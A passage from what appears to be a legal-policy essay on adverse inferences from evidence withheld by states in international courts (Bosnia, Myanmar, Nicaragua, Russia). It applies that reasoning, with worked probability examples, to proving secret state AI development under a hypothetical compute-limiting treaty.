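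In paragraphs 204 to 206 of the 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice did not shift the burden of proof. It observed that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, especially the tribunal's records, and had made ample use of it. Bosnia had also called a British general, Sir Richard Dannatt, to testify about the relationship between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. The Court added that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but it never said whether it had drawn any.

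Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented. He thought the full minutes could reasonably be expected to help answer the central questions of intent and attribution. In his view, the Court should have asked for them and, if Serbia still refused, either shifted the burden of proof or made freer use of inference, as it had been willing to do in 1949 when a state had exclusive control of the place where the evidence was. He found it unsatisfactory that the Court noted Bosnia's suggestion but gave it no effect.

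He was right that the Court should have requested the documents. The amount of other evidence was a poor reason not to ask, because that evidence was weakest on what the leaders in Belgrade had known and decided, which is where Bosnia's main claims failed. The request would also have taken the Court little effort. Serbia might have complied or offered the judges a private reading, and if it had refused outright, they would at least have had a formal refusal to assess.

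There was also reason to doubt that military secrecy was the only reason. Marlise Simons reported in The New York Times in April 2007 that, according to lawyers and others involved in Serbia's request for confidentiality, Belgrade had wanted to keep the full archive from the ICJ. Withholding a document because it would help an opponent in court is different from withholding it to protect military information, such as the location of radar.

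It is less clear what the judges should have inferred. The missing passages might have shown that Belgrade ordered the Srebrenica massacre, that it knew of the plan, or only that it had paid and armed the Bosnian Serb army more generously than it admitted. Serbia had a motive to hide all of these, but only the first two would have proved its responsibility for genocide or complicity. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal later used the Council's records in the trial of General Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff. They found that supplying the Bosnian Serb army was state policy, but did not find that Belgrade had ordered the massacre. (The appeals chamber acquitted Perišić in 2013.) It would therefore have been risky to infer that the minutes contained such an order.

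### Myanmar's closed territory

Myanmar denied investigators access to a whole region, whereas Serbia had withheld identifiable documents. The Fact-Finding Mission and the IIMM both had to work from outside Myanmar, so neither could examine graves or burnt houses. The Mission had to interview refugees in Bangladesh and elsewhere.

The parties drew opposite conclusions from this. According to Opinio Juris, Myanmar's counsel proposed that the Court judge each report by its source, method, quality and access, and argued that a report deserves no special weight merely because it comes from the United Nations. The Gambia accused Myanmar of trying to disqualify the investigators' work. The commentary points out that in mass atrocity cases, the evidence most like a court's own often exists because the state obstructed access.

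Myanmar's argument is partly right, because a report without site visits is less reliable than one with them, even when the state itself refused access. But the refusal explains why an applicant has no exhumations or ballistic tests, so a court should not treat their absence as a sign that the killings did not happen. Myanmar was also poorly placed to dismiss the investigators altogether. IIMM (2026) reported after the hearings that both parties had relied extensively on its material, and argued that independent investigators matter most where access is restricted and the standard of proof is high.

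On 27 January 2026 Yasmin Al Ameen, one of The Gambia's lawyers, told the judges that the Mission's figure of 10,000 deaths was a conservative underestimate, and that some experts' projections were more than twice as high. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026) reports that she accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide the true scale. The Court accepted 10,000 as a minimum, which seems sensible because obstruction is a reason to think that investigators missed some deaths but does not show how many.

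The Court dealt with Myanmar's non-co-operation in paragraphs 128 to 131 of its judgment, at the end of its discussion of evidential weight. It addressed the burden of proof much earlier, in a separate paragraph. This arrangement suggests that the judges saw non-co-operation as a factor in weighing the evidence, not as a reason to make Myanmar disprove the claim.

### The order to preserve evidence

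The Court had a firmer legal basis when Myanmar destroyed evidence, because its provisional measures of January 2020 had required Myanmar to preserve evidence related to the alleged genocidal acts. The Court has treated such orders as binding since its *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, so a state that ignores one breaks international law. By contrast, the only stated consequence of refusing a request under Article 49 is that the Court takes formal note of the refusal.

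In 2026 the judges found, by eleven votes to four, that Myanmar had violated the order. Myanmar had burned and destroyed the remnants of at least five Rohingya villages in May 2020, four months after the order, and in 2021 built at least one government base on the site of another. Judges Tomka and Kress, who thought genocide had not been proved, voted with the majority on this point.

The judges could make this finding without deciding why Myanmar had cleared the sites. Myanmar might have wanted to hide what had happened there, to stop the Rohingya from returning, or to use the land. Clearing the sites for any of these reasons would breach a duty to preserve evidence, but only the first reason would support an inference that the evidence was incriminating. The Court dealt with the breach in a separate part of the judgment, after it had found Myanmar responsible for genocide and decided what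 Myanmar had to do as a result.

An order like this can protect only the evidence that still exists when the Court makes it. In February 2018, nearly two years before The Gambia filed its case, Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had bulldozed at least 55 villages since late 2017. Satellite images can show that a village has disappeared, but they cannot replace physical evidence such as cartridge cases and bodies.

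### When a party stays away

A state can also refuse to take part in the case. Under Article 53, the other party may then ask the Court to decide in its favour, but the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. Many national courts would give a claimant judgment by default without examining the evidence so closely.

The Court first applied this rule to Albania. After losing in April 1949, Albania argued that the Court had no jurisdiction to set the amount of compensation, and did not attend the November hearing. The Court's order of 19 November, *Corfu Channel* (1949), cited Article 53 and the Court's power to obtain expert opinions. The Court had two experts examine Britain's figures. They reported on 2 December and then answered further questions from the judges, according to the case summary *International Court of Justice* (2009).

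The Court said that Article 53 did not oblige it to check every detail of an unopposed claim, which might be impossible in practice. It only had to satisfy itself, by any method it considered suitable, that the claim was well founded. The experts valued the destroyer *Saumarez* at slightly more than Britain had claimed, so the Court awarded the amount claimed. Britain was awarded £843,947 in total.

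Nicaragua's claim against the United States was a harder test because the facts were in dispute and the absent party had most of the evidence. The United States withdrew in January 1985, and the Court continued without it. In 1986 the Court held that "satisfy itself" meant reaching the same degree of certainty as in any other case, and that convincing evidence had to support the facts as far as the nature of the case allowed. It also said that a state must not profit from its absence, since this would put the state that appeared at a disadvantage.

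The judges tried to make up for the missing defence. They questioned Nicaragua's witnesses themselves and considered *Revolution Beyond Our Borders*, a State Department publication that set out the American case, although neither party had formally submitted it. Nicaragua still had to prove its claims. The Court found that the United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and had trained, armed and financed the contras. But it did not find enough evidence that the United States controlled the contras so closely as to be responsible for their violations of the laws of war.

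Absence still hurt the United States in practice. Its lawyers could not cross-examine Nicaragua's witnesses or add to the weak evidence that arms were still flowing to El Salvador. When it withdrew, the government said that much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not show to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. This worry was reasonable during the Cold War. But the United States was claiming self-defence, so the missing intelligence left a gap in its own case, and the Court did not need to draw an adverse inference to reject the defence.

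### How the Strasbourg court treats a refusal

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing than the International Court of Justice to use a government's silence against it. On 9 July 2025 it ruled in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, a case about the conflict in eastern Ukraine from 2014, the full-scale invasion of 2022, and the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Russia argued its case at a hearing in January 2022 but stopped taking part after the Council of Europe expelled it that March.

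The Strasbourg judges require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but accept that it may come from "sufficiently strong, clear and concordant inferences". Their rules expressly allow them to draw inferences when a party withholds relevant information or does not participate effectively. They do not treat absence as an admission, so they must still be satisfied that the claim is well founded. They unanimously held Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine and for the destruction of the aircraft. They also held that it had broken its duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to co-operate with the court.

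Russia's silence was only a small part of the proof about Flight MH17. Other evidence already pointed strongly towards Russia. An international team had used photographs, videos and intercepted calls to trace the missile launcher to a Russian air defence brigade, and a Dutch court had convicted three men in 2022. By staying away, Russia gave up the chance to offer the judges a credible alternative explanation.

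In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on Russia's refusal to disclose evidence when it held the state responsible for killing Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer poisoned in London. The court found beyond reasonable doubt that Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun had killed him with radioactive polonium. It was harder to prove that they had acted for the Russian state. The court considered that there was strong initial evidence of state involvement, which Russia could have rebutted by disclosing what its own investigation had found. Russia refused, and the court drew inferences from that refusal.

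This is close to what Bosnia had wanted the ICJ to do with the Supreme Defence Council minutes. However, the European Convention obliges governments to help the Strasbourg court establish the facts, and the court's rules allow judges to draw inferences when a government fails to do so. The ICJ has only Article 49 and a general duty of co-operation developed in its own case law. But Article 49 does not prevent the ICJ from reasoning in the same way, and *Carter* shows that a court can combine a demanding standard of proof with an adverse inference.

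### When silence is evidence of guilt

A refusal is evidence against a state only to the extent that a guilty state would be more likely to refuse than an innocent one. In the customs post example, suppose the judges initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that B's soldiers started the fire, and B then refuses their request for evidence. The table uses invented figures. B's chance of refusing is fixed at 90 per cent if its soldiers were responsible, and varies from row to row if they were not.

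| What B refuses | Chance that B would refuse if innocent | Probability that B's soldiers did it, after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| To give A the barracks' full duty roster | 60% | 60% |
| To let the judges alone read the roster for that night | 30% | 75% |
| To let a neutral expert look at tyre tracks on a public road | 10% | 90% |

An army has good reason to keep its duty roster from a neighbour, because the roster would reveal how many soldiers guard the border and when they change shifts. Its refusal to hand over the roster is therefore little evidence about the fire. Secrecy is a weaker excuse if the army is asked to show only one night's entries, and only to the judges, and it hardly justifies refusing access to a public road. A court that wants to draw conclusions from a refusal should first offer the state a way to protect its legitimate secrets. The ICJ did not do this with Britain's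 orders or Serbia's minutes.

B's refusal is also less informative if it never admits foreign investigators than if it normally admits them and made an exception after the fire. Many governments reject United Nations inquiries on principle because they regard them as biased or as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Selective disclosure can be more revealing than a blanket refusal. If B publishes the rosters for every night except the night of the fire, it would struggle to argue that rosters are too sensitive to publish.

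The judges also need to know that the evidence exists and that the state has it. A government emerging from a civil war may have lost its files, and a weak government may not know what its soldiers did. Deliberate destruction is more suspicious than loss, especially after a court has ordered the state to keep the material. Similarly, in American federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

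Even when a refusal looks suspicious, the state may be hiding something other than the alleged wrong. B's commander might be withholding the roster because half of his soldiers were absent without leave, or because the smugglers were paying him. The inference is safest when the withheld document is unlikely to contain anything embarrassing except the disputed fact.

For the gravest charges, a refusal will rarely be enough by itself. Even the last row of the table leaves a 10 per cent chance that B is innocent, which is too high for a court that must be fully convinced. But if the trucks and the boot prints had already brought the probability of B's guilt to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, the refusal in that row would raise the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent. Refusing to hand over the full roster would raise them only to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

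Some lawyers would go further and use adverse inferences as a penalty, so that no state could gain by hiding evidence. This would encourage disclosure, whereas the ICJ's current practice gives governments little reason to disclose anything harmful. Serbia, for example, withheld its minutes and still won on the main claims. But such a penalty is dangerous in genocide cases, because the Court could declare that a state had committed genocide when the judges did not think the evidence proved it. It would be better to treat the refusal as a separate wrong, as the Court did when it found that Myanmar had broken the order to preserve evidence. The state would then be held responsible for its obstruction, and the judges would not have to make findings about the contents of evidence they had not seen.

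## What would have to be proved about secret AI development

A state that secretly developed forbidden AI would control the site, the electricity records and most of the witnesses, so an accuser would depend heavily on circumstantial evidence. As of December 2026, no such case could come before the Court, because no treaty in force both forbids states from developing some kind of AI and gives the ICJ jurisdiction over breaches.

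The closest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first binding treaty aimed at keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Even if the convention were in force, it would not help an accuser much, because it does not prohibit any type of AI system, excludes national defence, and lets the parties choose how to settle their disputes.

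Governments have not agreed on rules for AI weapons either. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without launching treaty negotiations. Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

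A future AI treaty could give the Court jurisdiction through a clause like Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Without such a clause, the respondent state would have to consent in some other way, and neither the United States nor China has a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction.

### What a treaty might forbid

Most proposals restrict computing power, because training an AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas. Training is the process in which a model learns from data.

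The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, has published a full draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

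Proposals usually express the limit as a number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the published limits, which differ widely. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, while two other proposals would set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

Depending on which limit a treaty sets, an accuser might have to find a modest building or a huge industrial site. Researchers measure computing power in H100s, a chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s would pass the lower limit in about a month, but 100,000 of them would need more than nine months to pass the higher one.

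Some proposals cover more than computing power. *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy recommendation from the AI Futures Project, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Under a treaty on those lines, keeping AI research secret could itself be a breach.

Under a treaty that limits computing power, the applicant would probably have to prove four elements:

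- a facility exists;
- its computing power exceeds the limit;
- its operators use it for something the treaty forbids;
- the state is responsible, either because the operators' conduct is legally its own or because it knew and had a duty to stop them.

If the treaty required states to declare every data centre above a certain size, the applicant would not have to prove what the operators were doing there.

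### Whether the facility exists

An AI data centre uses a great deal of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so the most likely signs of one are cooling equipment in satellite images and unexplained demand on the power grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds the records of companies that supply data centres, because these contain many specialised components besides chips. It also suggests news reports and social media posts about construction. Baker and colleagues expect such reports and satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

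Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well these methods work on sites with the computing power of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s. For each size, they asked what would still distinguish the site from ordinary buildings. They did not calculate an overall chance of detection.

A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so its cooling equipment looks out of place. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to detect data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

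They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. If a state tries to hide a site, they think observers cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. These conclusions are tentative because the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of public material, with only four sites below that threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

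The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing power a state could divert. A reader quotes the estimate in the comments on the group's *Plan A* (2026), a list of ideas for further research. The group is 80 per cent confident that, if a competent Chinese effort started a year before an agreement, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the group's policies competently. It comes from a model, since nobody has ever broken such an agreement, and the group reports that its members had different intuitions about it.

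The words "unambiguous evidence" are important for a court. The American government might have ambiguous signs well before it had unambiguous evidence, and it would have to bring those signs to the Court.

A method can also be good at finding secret sites and still provide weak proof, because it may flag many innocent ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial sites and one of them is a secret AI data centre. A method always flags the secret site but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 11 sites, and any one of them has only a 9 per cent chance of being the secret one. (These numbers are invented. Clymer's success rate above 10 MW is a real figure, but it measures only how many data centres his program caught, not how many other buildings it mistook for them.)

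Heavy, steady power use has many innocent explanations. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock, and so do cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW. Data centres are also too common to be suspicious in themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low.

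### Whether its computing power exceeds the limit

Once investigators have found a site, they can estimate its computing power from its electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW. The research group Epoch AI makes such estimates for known data centres. According to its *Methodology*, analysts combine satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, then use models to estimate power capacity and computing power.

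If investigators cannot read a site's electricity meter, they may have to estimate its power use from images of the cooling equipment. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's capacity estimates using this method can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. A site that appears to use 130 MW might therefore use anything from 65 to 260 MW, enough for between 50,000 and 200,000 H100s. If the treaty's limit were 100,000, investigators could not tell from the images whether the site had exceeded it. The operators might also have older chips that do less work for the same electricity, or might use half the building for ordinary storage.

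A limit on the total operations in a training run is even harder to check from outside. The accuser would have to show how long the run lasted and that all the chips were working on the same model. Electricity use alone would not prove a violation, because a year of small, lawful projects could use as much as one unlawful run.

Chip sales are the other main source. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. This gives a rough maximum for the size of the largest hidden site but does not help to locate one.

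Governments could do better with the manufacturers' customer records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Out of 20.2 million chips, that would leave about 300,000 untracked.

The obvious alternative explanation for missing chips is smuggling for profit. Epoch AI counted public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, though Epoch AI is almost certain that the true amount smuggled into China is higher. Because smuggling for profit can account for so many missing chips, a missing shipment is only weak evidence of a secret government project.

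### Whether the use is forbidden

Purpose would probably be the hardest element to prove, as it was in the genocide cases. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, admits that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". A site that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that runs a permitted model for customers. Steady power use through the night might suggest training, because customer demand may fall at night, but it would also fit weather forecasting, drug research or customers in several time zones.

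Inspectors could look inside declared sites. Baker and colleagues propose cameras to make sure nobody tampers with the chips, and several proposals would have inspectors rerun part of a declared computation and compare the results. These methods do not help with a site that inspectors have never entered. For such a site, the accuser would need documents, intercepted messages or an insider. Scher and Thiergart mention spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by an international body.

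An insider may be the only person who can say directly what the chips were doing. But insiders can lie, misunderstand a project they know only in part, or repeat gossip. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying largely on an Iraqi engineer codenamed "Curveball", who later admitted he had made the story up. The ICJ has been cautious about such witnesses since the Corfu Channel case, in which Kovacic testified about mines he had not seen anyone lay.

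A ban on research would be even harder to enforce in court than a ban on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Some are meant to uncover covert projects, some apply to organisations and chips that states have declared, and others are meant to stop dangerous knowledge and equipment from spreading. The paper ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Even a good method might show only that certain scientists worked together, and they could reply that they were studying how to make permitted systems safer.

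### Whether the state is responsible

If the army or a ministry runs the site, its conduct is the state's own. If a private company runs it, the applicant would have to prove, under the test the Court applied to Serbia, that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its effective control in this particular project. State ownership of the company would not be enough by itself.

Likely evidence of state involvement includes military guards, government payments, a procurement contract, and regular visits by officials. But governments also subsidise lawful data centres, guard sensitive ones and send ministers to open them. The company might have deceived the government about its work, or rented the computers to a foreign customer. In that last case, the Court would face the same problem as in *Oil Platforms*, where the attacker might have been a state that was not a party to the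 case.

The treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring states to prevent forbidden projects on their territory. The applicant would then need to prove only that the government knew, or perhaps should have known, about the project. Under the 1949 reasoning on territorial control, the applicant could rely more freely on indirect evidence to prove this.

It should be fairly easy to infer that officials knew about a large site. A grid operator would almost certainly notice a company connecting a 130 MW building to a public grid, and regulators may have to approve the connection. That would prove that officials knew about a data centre, but not that they knew what its computers were doing. Judge Zoričić had a similar doubt about the Albanian guards in 1949.

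### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. State A accuses State B of running a secret AI data centre above a treaty's limit. Before looking at the evidence, a judge thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the accusation is true, or odds of 1 to 19. A then offers three signs:

- **Power use.** Electricity demand in one region of B has risen, and nobody can explain why. This is 8 times as likely if B has such a site as if it does not.
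- **Missing chips.** A large consignment bound for B has disappeared from the sales records. This is 5 times as likely if B has the site.
- **An insider.** A technician says he worked there. This is 6 times as likely if B has the site.

Statisticians call these numbers likelihood ratios. If the signs are independent, the judge can multiply them to get 8 × 5 × 6 = 240. The odds rise from 1:19 to 240:19, and the probability from 5 per cent to about 93 per cent. The strongest sign, the power use, would have raised the probability only to 30 per cent on its own.

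But the signs may not be independent. Suppose B is having a commercial boom and many firms are opening small data centres, all below the limit. The boom would explain the electricity demand, and also the chips if some firms had bought them through careless or dishonest dealers.

The ratio for the chips then has to change. If chips go missing in 50 per cent of states with a secret site and 10 per cent of states without one, the original ratio is 5. But the share might be 25 per cent among innocent states with an unexplained rise in power use, because many of them are having a boom. Once the judge knows about the power use, the missing chips are only 50 ÷ 25 = 2 times as likely if B has the site as if it doesn't. The combined ratio falls to 8 × 2 × 6 = 96, and the probability to about 83 per cent.

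A now asks to inspect the region, and B refuses. If a guilty state would be 3 times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, the probability rises again, to about 94 per cent.

| Evidence so far | If all the signs are independent | If a boom could explain both power and chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Power use | 30% | 30% |
| Missing chips | 68% | 46% |
| Insider | 93% | 83% |
| Refused inspection | 97% | 94% |

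The ratio for the refusal depends on what B would have to reveal, as with the duty roster in the customs post example. War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, argues that each additional check on an AI agreement may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting the checks leaves doubt about compliance. If B had refused even to let the electricity meters be read, the ratio would have been higher.

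The prior probability matters here too, as it did in the customs post example. The three independent signs would raise a prior of 1 per cent, instead of 5, to only about 71 per cent, and a prior of 20 per cent to about 98 per cent. No such treaty has ever existed, so there is no record of past violations to base the prior on.

### Several uncertain elements

The example also covers only part of the case. A judge who thinks it 94 per cent likely that B has a site above the limit still has to decide whether its use is forbidden and whether B is responsible for it.

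Suppose the judge is 90 per cent certain of each of the four elements, and that the elements are independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. A judge who considered each element separately might call every one highly probable, even though there was about a one in three chance that at least one was false. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all four are true would be 41 per cent, so the accusation as a whole would be more likely false than true. To be 90 per cent certain of the whole accusation, the judge would need to be more than 97 per cent certain of each element.

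The elements of a real case would probably overlap, which usually makes the problem smaller. A document in which B's defence minister orders a forbidden training run at a named site would support all four elements, and if it were genuine, all four would probably be true. If each element is 90 per cent certain, the probability that all four are true can be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two can be false together, to 90 per cent, if they must be all true or all false.

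### Why courts do not reason in figures

A judge in a real case would have no reliable source for numbers like these. *People v. Collins*, a California robbery case, shows the danger of using such numbers without evidence. Witnesses had described a blonde woman with a ponytail, and a bearded Black man with a moustache in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assigned a probability to each feature, multiplied them, and told the jury there was only one chance in 12 million that a random couple would match. The Supreme Court of California overturned the conviction in 1968. The prosecutor had no evidence for his figures and had treated the features as independent, although many men with beards also have moustaches.

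English judges have also resisted the method. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case that depended on DNA evidence, a defence expert showed the jury how to combine all the evidence with the formula from the example above. The Court of Appeal thought this made the jurors' task unnecessarily complex, and that they should weigh evidence with common sense.

An international court has further reasons to be cautious about using probabilities. To choose a prior probability, the judges would have to say how likely a particular government was to cheat before they heard the case against it. B would understandably object if that figure reflected its reputation or political system. Fifteen judges could also choose fifteen different priors, and the percentage they published would look far more exact than the guesses behind it. The percentage would not show how thorough the investigation was either. A 93 per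 cent probability based on three pieces of information may change completely when a fourth arrives, whereas one based on a long inquiry with access to the site is less likely to change so much.

These are good reasons not to put a number in a judgment, but judges can make the same mistakes in words. A judge who calls the power use "suggestive" and the missing chips "corroborating" may count a single boom in data centres twice, just as the Californian prosecutor counted facial hair twice, and the error will be harder to see because there is no multiplication to check.

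The lawyers could use the arithmetic to decide what evidence to look for next. In the example, A would gain little from more records of missing chips, because the boom would explain those too. It would gain much more from evidence that the boom could not explain, such as a power line that supplies one large undeclared building. B's best defence would be to show that the firms exist, where they are, and how much electricity they use.

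## Which threshold would suit an allegation of secret AI development

A government that suspects a rival of secretly building forbidden AI will seldom be certain, so the outcome of the case could depend on the standard of proof. The Court's Statute does not set one, but the drafters of an AI treaty could. They should start by comparing the harm of wrongly finding a violation with the harm of missing a real one.

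### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

A court can condemn an innocent state or clear a guilty one. Call the cost of a false finding F and the cost of a missed breach M. If the probability of a breach is p, then a finding of breach has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm only if the state is innocent. Dismissing the claim has an expected cost of p × M. The court should find a breach when dismissal would cost more, so when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, the rule is:

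p > F ÷ (F + M)

| How the two costs compare | Calculation | Find a breach if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| A false finding is ten times as bad | 10 ÷ (10 + 1) | 91% |
| They are equally bad | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) | 50% |
| A missed breach is four times as bad | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) | 20% |

The ten-to-one ratio matches the English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But a court that used the 91 per cent threshold would not necessarily clear ten guilty states for every innocent one it condemned, because the actual ratio would depend on how many of the accused were guilty and how good the evidence was.

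The appropriate threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two possible errors. In *Burden of Proof*, a study of how much evidence courts should require, Kaplow (2012) points out that multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the balance unchanged. The danger of advanced AI therefore does not settle the threshold by itself, because it may increase both harms.

The formula also shows how a court's threshold weighs the two kinds of error. A court that requires 95 per cent certainty in effect treats a false finding as 19 times as bad as a missed breach, while one that requires 75 per cent treats it as three times as bad.

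M should include only the harm that a finding would have prevented. If a guilty state would continue its programme despite a finding against it, M is small, however dangerous the programme is. F could still be high, because a hostile neighbour might use a false finding as an excuse for an attack.

Someone who thinks that AI could cause human extinction might set M a thousand times higher than F, which would make the threshold 0.1 per cent. In the data centre example, the judge gave the accusation a 5 per cent chance before hearing any evidence, which would already be enough to find against State B. A state that expected the Court to condemn it whether or not it complied with the treaty would also have little reason to comply.

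One undeclared site might not lead to a catastrophe. To estimate M, the harm from missing a real breach, the drafters would therefore have to multiply the harm of a catastrophe by the chance that the breach would lead to one, and then by the chance that a finding would prevent it. F, the harm from a false finding, would have to include the risk of a war between nuclear-armed states. M might still be larger than F, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

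### How a threshold changes behaviour

The formula assumes that the accused state has already either cheated or not. Kaplow's main argument is that the threshold also affects what people do beforehand. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, because wrongdoers are more likely to be penalized, but it also discourages ("chills") harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones.

In his example, a slightly lower threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, which deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. If each act does 300 of harm, society gains almost 200 for each one deterred. The expected penalty for a harmless act also rises, from 10 to 12, which deters people who would have gained about 11 from it. On these figures, the lower threshold is worthwhile unless it deters about 18 or more harmless acts for each harmful one.

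Kaplow concludes that the threshold should be low when there is little harmless activity to chill and the harmful acts are extremely damaging and easy to deter. When the reverse is true, a court should demand very strong evidence. He also shows that a higher threshold can produce more false findings, because weaker deterrence leads to more wrongdoing and so to more investigations, some of which reach the wrong result.

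Kaplow was writing about domestic courts, so applying his analysis to an AI treaty is an extrapolation. A low threshold might deter harmless activity, such as building commercial data centres just below the limit or lawful military computing that a government wants to keep secret. It might also lead states to refuse to join the treaty. The chilling effect would be smaller if a state could clear itself easily, for example by declaring a site and letting neutral inspectors examine it.

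A threshold's effect on cheating is harder to judge. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from secret AI may accept a high risk of condemnation. The threshold also matters only once somebody has found the site. Suppose outsiders find one secret site in five. If the Court condemned 90 per cent of the states caught instead of 60 per cent, a cheating state's overall risk of condemnation would rise only from 12 to 18 per cent, whereas better detection could raise it much more.

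Kaplow takes a different approach to decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug. These resemble a doctor's choice about whether to operate, which depends on how likely the disease is and how surgery would affect healthy and sick patients. The error-cost formula suits such decisions. A ruling on secret AI development would partly be a decision about future conduct, because its most urgent purpose would be to stop a programme that was still running.

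### The case for each standard

The best argument for requiring fully conclusive evidence is that governments might use a finding to justify sanctions or war. The most likely defendants include states with nuclear weapons. Their accusers might also be commercial rivals, who would benefit if sanctions slowed a competitor's AI industry. An innocent state could not easily clear its name, since it would have to show that it had no hidden data centre anywhere in its territory.

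However, an accuser might never be able to meet this standard, because a government that kept its engineers quiet could nearly always leave some doubt about what the chips were doing.

Supporters of the balance of probabilities can argue that a missed breach may be irreversible. A trained model is a set of files that its owners can copy and move, so a ruling that comes a year late may be too late to contain it. The other parties would be holding back their own AI development while the state in breach gained an advantage. A false finding would be easier to correct if its only consequence were an order to open the site to inspection, because an innocent state could comply and show what was there.

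That argument is strong for an order to open a site, but weaker for a public declaration that a state has cheated, because other governments might act on a mistaken declaration before anyone corrected it.

Clear and convincing evidence suits someone who thinks a false finding would be only a few times worse than a missed violation. If it would be three or four times as bad, the threshold should be 75 to 80 per cent. At that level, unexplained electricity use would not be enough by itself, but several independent signs might be, even without a document from inside the programme. The standard's weakness is that it is vague, so one judge may take "highly probable" to mean 75 per cent and another may take it to mean 90.

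The treaty could also use several thresholds, which rise with the consequences. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, finds legal standards surprisingly inflexible, since criminal courts use the same one for war crimes and for petty theft. An AI treaty could require:

- reasonable grounds to believe, for an inspection;
- clear and convincing evidence, for a finding of breach;
- fully conclusive evidence, for *countermeasures*, which are normally unlawful steps, such as suspending a trade agreement, that an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. They may not involve force.

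This arrangement follows from the formula because F rises at each step. An unnecessary inspection embarrasses an innocent state and exposes some of its secrets, while unjustified countermeasures could damage its economy. Inspections also produce evidence for the next decision.

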